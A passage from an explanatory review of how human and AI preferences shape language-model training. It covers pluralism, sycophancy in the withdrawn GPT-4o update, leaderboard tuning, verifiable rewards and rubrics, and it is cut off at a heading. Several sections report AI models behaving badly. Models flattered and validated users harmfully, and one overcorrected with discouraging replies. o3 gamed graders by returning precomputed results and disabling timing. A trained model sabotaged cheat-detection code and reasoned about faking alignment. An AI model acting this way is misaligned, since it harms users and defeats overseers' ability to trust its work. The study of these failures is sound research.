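Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to reflect different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But the English replies of 21 language models almost all fell within one small part of that range and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

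This undermines the usual way of collecting comparisons, in which a model writes several answers and people pick one. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained a reply reflecting traditional values, so labelers who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose one. When the researchers told a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In a test with simulated preferences, fine-tuning towards a given value barely worked with ordinary samples, but with the varied ones the new model won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original. The same AI judge supplied the preferences and graded the results, so the test shows that a model can learn such values but doesn't show that readers would like the outcome. The team then used varied samples to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with at least ten people judging each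 of 2,582 prompts.

### Broader pools and separate models

The simplest remedy is to hire a wider range of labelers, and the PRISM simulation supports this up to a point. Those labelers need varied answers to choose from. Hiring them also doesn't solve the 60–40 problem, because with a single reward, a broader pool changes who is in the majority but the minority still loses out.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Santurkar and colleagues found that instructing an existing model to answer as a member of a group brought only modest improvements, so researchers have recently trained separate models. *PALMs* (2026) describes one model per country, trained on the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a long-running values survey, using language models to turn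 the answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. Training a model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's cultural profile, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more representative of their countries. But they were choosing the response more typical of values commonly held there, not the one they would rather receive. Because people differ so much within each country, a national model may repeat the majority problem on a smaller scale.

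Personal models avoid that, but they need many choices from each user, and they may tell people what they already believe, creating the echo chambers that Santurkar and colleagues warn of. The effects could be much worse. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement only to the users who rewarded it. A model tuned to one group can also affect people outside it, who had no say in its training.

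### Rules for combining preferences

If one model must serve everyone, developers can at least choose openly how to combine people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for using social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. Standard RLHF already ranks answers by Borda count, which is their average win rate. Halpern and colleagues note the common criticism that this rule can favour bland answers few people mind over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

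It is also sensitive to near-duplicates. In the earlier example with the secular reply, A, and the religious reply, B, we could add B′, a copy of B with slightly worse wording that everyone ranks just below B.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although 60% of people still prefer A. Language models often produce near-copies, so the learned ranking can depend on how often each kind of answer appears.

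Another rule, Copeland's, ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities each wins, and would keep A first. Halpern and colleagues show that developers effectively adopt Copeland's rule when they replace several labelers' choices with a majority vote before fitting the reward model. But the rule treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous one, which disadvantages large minorities.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping several winners. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability of being chosen, such that no rival is expected to beat the choice. On votes from the Chatbot Arena website, the standard lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which served some language groups noticeably less well. The paper's version maximizes the win rate of the worst-served group, and it spread the probability over four models. Someone still has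 to decide which groups to protect, and dividing voters by age or religion instead of language might give a different result.

### Written principles

A company can instead write down how its model should behave and have an AI judge apply those principles. In a sense, OpenAI's researchers had already written principles in their instructions to labelers. Publishing the principles lets outsiders see and dispute the choices. The drawback is that this approach concentrates power. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI judges shift decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge and whoever prompts it.

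A public panel could write the principles, as in a 2023 Anthropic experiment that Kirk and colleagues cite. That gives more people a say, but Halpern and colleagues observe that the same problem recurs when the principles are written. The panel's members will disagree, so some rule must combine their views, and someone must decide what to do when two principles conflict.

Agreement on principles may also be a weaker guide to people's choices than it seems. Most PRISM participants said it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, but the importance they gave a quality in the survey was only weakly related to the weight they gave it when choosing between actual replies.

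## Observations of deployed systems: what user approval did in practice

A company with a popular chatbot can also learn what people want by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply and counting its users' clicks. These ratings cost almost nothing and, unlike those in the InstructGPT evaluation, come from the people who asked the questions. But the company can't screen or instruct these users, and each click rates one reply instead of comparing two. Users also have a stake in the answer when they ask about their own ideas, work or relationships.

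### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made users' feedback clicks part of the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. It explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

According to the second post, OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several weighted reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

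Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added a reward of this kind, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its first post, OpenAI describes clicks as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Both could be right if OpenAI had previously used clicks for something else, such as choosing training examples.

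The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided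 that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. More clicks could therefore mean better answers or more flattering ones. Gehrmann warned about this situation, in which developers evaluate a model with the measure they trained it on. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side, which suggests that a sycophantic model would do well in an A/B test.

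OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the first weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

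OpenAI could tell from its own records what it had changed, what its tests had shown and what they had left out. It also went back to the earlier version, which it says gives more balanced responses, and that is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour.

The company was much less sure which part was responsible. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

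An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a candid one, and the click signal scores it 0.3 above. If the click signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$\Delta r = -0.2(1-w) + 0.3w = 0.5w - 0.2$$

Flattering answers earn less reward than non-flattering ones as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Suppose the starting model flatters users 20% of the time and the KL penalty's strength is 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, the share of flattering answers falls to about 5% when $w$ is 0.1 and rises to about 29% when $w$ is 0.5. Any other change that reduced the primary signal's penalty for flattery would lower the 0.4 threshold, so two changes could each pass testing alone but fail when combined.

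OpenAI's posts give no weights, no sycophancy scores from before and after the update, and no results from repeating the training without the click signal. Repeating the training that way would show how much the clicks mattered. The episode is consistent with the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which feedback from users taught a model to please them, but without that experiment it can't confirm that the same mechanism was at work.

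### Changes to the release process

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

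In the first post, the company had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but it may do little about flattery they continue to enjoy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the AI that supported them.

### Style and length in public votes

Outsiders can't examine what ChatGPT users click, but they can study votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena). Visitors enter prompts and compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Developers and journalists follow this ranking closely, so companies have a reason to train their models to rank well.

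In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organization behind the site estimated how much of a model's score came from the look of its answers. It added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each difference. For length, the difference is $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, rescaled so that its effect is comparable with the others. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

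Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. If one unit of the rescaled difference is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response that is longer by that amount raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. This is a modest advantage in a single vote, but the top models were close enough together that it moved some of them a long way in the ranking.

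| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Tone also affected which answers users preferred. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

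These analyses agree with the laboratory findings that human judges favour assertive answers and that reward models favour long ones. But nobody assigned the styles at random, so a longer answer may win because it includes reasoning the question needed, and a cheerful model may also be a better one. LMSYS and Arena both acknowledge this limitation. Only an experiment that varied an answer's style while holding its content fixed could separate the effects of style and content.

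Other researchers disagree about how far the votes also reflect substance. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71% of the gain for coding. Surge AI rechecked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate random votes would produce if every vote had a clear winner. Surge sells judgements from trained labelers, which compete with user votes, so its figure needs an independent check.

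Voters' tastes can also enter a reward model through its training data. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to cause a significant preference for a particular format.

### Llama 4: a model made for the voters

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, which later called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, called the model an "experimental chat version" and advertised its score of 1417. It ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who downloaded the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on LMArena.

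LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick's head-to-head results, changed its policies and tested the public version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the public version placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were all months older. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported Meta's defence that it experiments with many versions and had optimized the experimental one for chat. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models.

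The experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for style and sentiment, so style probably accounts for part of its success. The gap between the two versions shows that tuning for voters can greatly improve a model's rank. But Meta has not published how it trained the experimental version, so it is unclear what kind of reward produced the improvement or how much the tuning reduced accuracy.

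### Choosing the best of 27 models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could also raise their scores by testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the best. They analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

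Part of the advantage is luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that the simulation behind the paper's larger estimates used an arbitrary amount of variation. The paper also describes that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

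A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which adds only about two extra wins per hundred votes.

LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This argument holds only if votes measure quality. Choosing among 27 versions by votes is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of summaries, and it selects for everything voters like, including length and cheerfulness. Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for tastes that the new voters share.

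Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training a model on data from the site. Within a fixed training budget, they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had mostly learned to do well on prompts of this kind. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure what human voters would prefer.

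LMArena's May 2025 policy lets every company test several versions of a model before release. If a company tests more than ten at once, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to require companies to publish the scores of versions they abandon, which the site still doesn't do.

### Sycophancy in 2026

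Developers now commonly report on sycophancy when they release a model, though often without figures that outsiders can compare. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a note on "wet blanket" responses, in which a model overcorrects and discourages people without good reason. A test that counts only agreement would miss that failure. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 says that the model "shows reduced sycophancy" (quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models*, 2026).

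xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also describes a countermeasure. During training, a language model judges how severe any undesirable behaviour is, and the training program lowers the reward accordingly. The company lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies it assesses. Such a penalty might have helped with GPT-4o, provided that the judge recognized flattery and the penalty was large enough to outweigh the users' clicks.

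Companies still collect users' reactions. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes asking for feedback after a launch and using it to improve models, but it does not specify whether any of that feedback becomes a reward.

Independent tests avoid the problem of companies grading themselves, but they measure different things. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models across three generations. Keough used five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific a refusal is, arguing that pass-or-fail tests hide degrees of sycophancy. The scores agreed well with human raters' scores (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

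BullshitBench, which Arena published in March 2026, tests models with questions that rest on a nonsensical premise, like the one about eating socks that misled InstructGPT. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. These results show that developers can largely prevent this failure but that many have not. But accepting a nonsensical premise is only one form of over-agreeableness, and a model may do so simply because it failed to detect the problem.

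### Allegations in court

Lawsuits allege much more serious harm than these tests measure. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that tracks such cases. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the alleged problem extends well beyond the few days of the April 2025 update.

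The Japanese site also lists an earlier suit, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes how that case is bringing the issue before a jury. More suits followed in 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

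On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and create dependency. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

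These are allegations, and the complaints are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs. Lawyers choose the most serious cases, and OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, many of whom would be in crisis whatever the chatbot wrote. To blame the reward, a plaintiff would have to show that the replies were too agreeable, that they contributed to the harm, and that training on approval had made them that way. A court could hold OpenAI liable without deciding whether training was the cause. But courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, which could show how OpenAI weighted its reward signals and what its testers had reported.

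## Experiments with checkable rewards, rubrics and AI judges

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 on reward signals that included users' clicks and whether answers were correct. For some tasks, a program can check correctness without human judgment. Rewards from such checks have become a major part of training since late 2024. They partly reverse the move to human preferences, because a researcher again writes the scoring rule in advance, as with BLEU. For tasks without a definite answer, developers still train on preferences, but a language model now often supplies them.

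### Testing an answer instead of comparing its wording

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The objective is the same as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, but a checking function replaces the reward model:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10 after some pilot experiments.

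Suppose a model is asked how many workers a company has after starting with 1,400, cutting 200 jobs and then hiring 50 people. The reference text is "the company has 1,250 workers left".

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "the company has 1,150 workers left" | "cutting 200 and hiring 50 leaves 1,250" |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Verifiable reward | 0 | 10 |

Like ROUGE, the checker needs a reference, but it uses only the number 1,250, which determines whether the answer is right. ROUGE gives that number no more weight than the word "the". With a verifiable reward, the policy can reach the answer by any route and in any words.

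For other tasks, a program can run code against tests or check whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs. People still decide what to ask, what the right answer is and what counts as passing. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers had 7,655 programming-contest problems without public tests, so they used a language model to write candidate tests. They discarded tests that correct submissions failed and kept sets of tests that caught faulty submissions. The tests therefore rely largely on the judgement of programmers who had already solved the problems.

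A check on the final answer does not test the reasoning behind it. About 22,000 of the questions in the DeepSeek data were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are written in ordinary prose.

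### What each stage added to Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers published scores after each training stage, which show roughly what each stage contributed. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference comparisons, and finally PPO on about 30,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Those prompts covered school maths, competition maths and instructions with checkable constraints.

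| Model and test | After fine-tuning | After preferences | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, school maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B, chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
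| 70B, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, competition maths (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

The preference stage raised average scores much more than verifiable rewards did, and for the smallest model this was true even on maths. But the comparison is unfair to verifiable rewards, because they came last, when the easy improvements had already happened, and targeted only three of the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model also had about 271,000 preference pairs to learn from. On competition maths, the largest model lost 3.5 points in the preference stage and then gained 7.4 from verifiable rewards.

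GPT-4o, rather than people, provided the preferences in this recipe. It rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues also tried four other judge models on a sample of 10,000 prompts. The resulting policies had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice among these judges made little difference.

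They also tested adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. On school maths, the policies did better with the verifiable reward alone, and the combined reward made average scores noisier. When answers can already be checked as right or wrong, a reward model's score mostly adds the model's own errors.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of checking

The DeepSeek team trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without any example answers from people. It started with a pretrained model and gave a reward for a correct final answer, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers. An algorithm called GRPO then turned each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

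$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The group's average reward serves as a baseline, like the one in REINFORCE, so GRPO does not need PPO's value function. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the policy has nothing to learn from them. Training therefore needs questions that the policy answers correctly only some of the time.

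R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although nobody had supplied examples of this. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the work "quite influential".

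Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not using a learned reward model on reasoning tasks. They had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. R1-Zero's run was long, at 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty did not limit how far the policy could move overall from its starting point. With a learned reward, moving that far would risk the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

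R1-Zero was not a good assistant, however, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the full model, R1, the team had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, used a language model to produce more in that style, and had people check the results. The team also added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores, but the team kept it because people find the output easier to read, a preference that a simple word count can measure well enough.

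Helpfulness has no such formula, so the team kept a reward model for it. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, provided the comparisons, judging each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones. They trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

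Only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps used these two reward models. With more steps, the policy began to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the policy's results on programming-contest problems got worse.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
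| Graduate-level science (GPQA, %) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, %) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Chat (ArenaHard, %) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage improved the chat scores most. This fits the view that correctness rewards alone do little to improve the qualities people notice in conversation. An earlier stage of R1's training, which used only rule-based rewards, raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

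The size of the final gain is less convincing. A GPT-4 model judges both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so training had in effect prepared the policy for that judge. The final stage also included more maths and code, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the reward models. On GPQA, R1's score remained below R1-Zero's. Training for readability and general helpfulness may have reduced its ability in science, but too much changed between the two models to say which step was responsible.

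Guo and colleagues cite writing as a task that is hard to build a reliable reward for. For such tasks, they relied on supervised examples with human annotation and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

### Preferences supplied by a language model

Using a model to judge harmlessness goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), from Anthropic. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. A model criticized and revised its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose between them according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

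Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also explained its objections more often instead of simply refusing. However, the researchers told these crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people whose labels had trained the older assistant had no such instruction, which weakens the comparison. When trained for too long, the new assistant also included stock phrases of reassurance in its replies to many harmful requests.

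People still made the important decisions in this method by writing the principles and supplying every judgement of helpfulness. The AI judge applied the principles to more cases than the researchers could have read.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one policy on each kind of label, using the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work and two sets of Anthropic conversations, and had people evaluate the results.

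| Result, as judged by people | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the imitation-trained model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the imitation-trained model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

People split evenly when asked to choose between summaries from the two policies. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The best AI labels matched human choices on summaries about 78% of the time, close to the rate at which Stiennon and colleagues' labelers matched the researchers.

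Most of these experiments used a judge much larger than the policy, so the policy might have been learning from a better model. But when the judge was the same size as the policy, people still preferred the new summaries 68% of the time over those from the imitation-trained model. A judge no larger than the policy can evidently recognize some improvements that it doesn't reliably make itself.

These results are strong evidence that AI labels can replace new human labels for tasks like short summaries, where models and people largely agree. Human preferences still influence the process, because a judge such as GPT-4o was itself trained with RLHF and passes on what it learned, including any mistakes.

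### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A general question such as "Which answer is better?" leaves a judge to decide what matters. A rubric breaks the decision into criteria for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such criteria to train models on medicine and science questions that have no single checkable answer. In the simplest version, a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

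$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight.

Suppose a rubric is used to grade answers to a question about a headache after a fall. An essential criterion, with weight 1.0, is that the answer says to seek urgent care if confusion or vomiting develops. An important one, with weight 0.7, is that it asks about blood-thinning drugs. An optional one, with weight 0.3, is that it uses plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. One that leaves out the warning but meets the other two scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.50. The second answer could be dangerous but scores only 0.15 lower, so the weights matter a great deal.

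In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This avoids fixed weights but makes the score harder to trace. This version generally worked better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method improved on a judge without a rubric by up to about a relative 30%.

Language models wrote most of their rubrics with access to a reference answer. Policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer performed worse. Human knowledge therefore entered mostly through the reference answers. HealthBench itself depends on people more directly, because 262 physicians helped write its criteria.

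Rubrics make it easier to see why an answer scored well, and people can correct a bad criterion without collecting thousands of new comparisons. However, the criteria are hard to write. If nobody thinks to include one about invented statistics, an answer can gain points for containing them. Gehrmann describes rubric scoring as a popular approach and argues that using several kinds of reward can reduce the problems of optimizing a single objective. This helps most when the rewards fail to catch different problems.

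By 2026, rubric rewards were a standard part of post-training. AI companies now pay professionals to write criteria, and rubric rewards are one use for them.

### When the policy exploits the test

Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model only if the check covers what people want. One of Tülu 3's instruction prompts asked for the length of a pen and required the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly" in the reply. A program can confirm that both words are there, but not that the reply makes sense. When the KL penalty was weak, some policies learned to pass such checks with text that had no meaningful content. Paulus and colleagues had the same problem with ROUGE in 2017, but here it occurred even though the checks were perfectly accurate about the constraints they tested.

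Code offers more ways to pass without doing the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. On one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct result that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR attributes the gap to the model being able to read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

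These evaluations tested a finished model, so they don't prove that verifiable rewards taught o3 to do this. They do suggest keeping the scoring program where the policy can't see or change it, as a precaution.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

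Once the model had learned to exploit the tests, it also misbehaved in ways the researchers had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its answers.

The researchers then applied RLHF using ordinary chat prompts. Human preferences corrected the model's behaviour in chat, the situation the training covered, but the model remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable was simpler and worked better. The model still exploited the tests, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

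The study is evidence that a faulty test can do damage beyond the tasks it scores. The 12% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training leads to sabotage, because the researchers taught the model about the tricks and chose tasks where they would work. A policy that exploited a test based on paragraph count would probably just write bad paragraphs. Exploiting a coding test is more like deliberate cheating, which may be why it affected other behaviour.

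### How reliable are AI judges?

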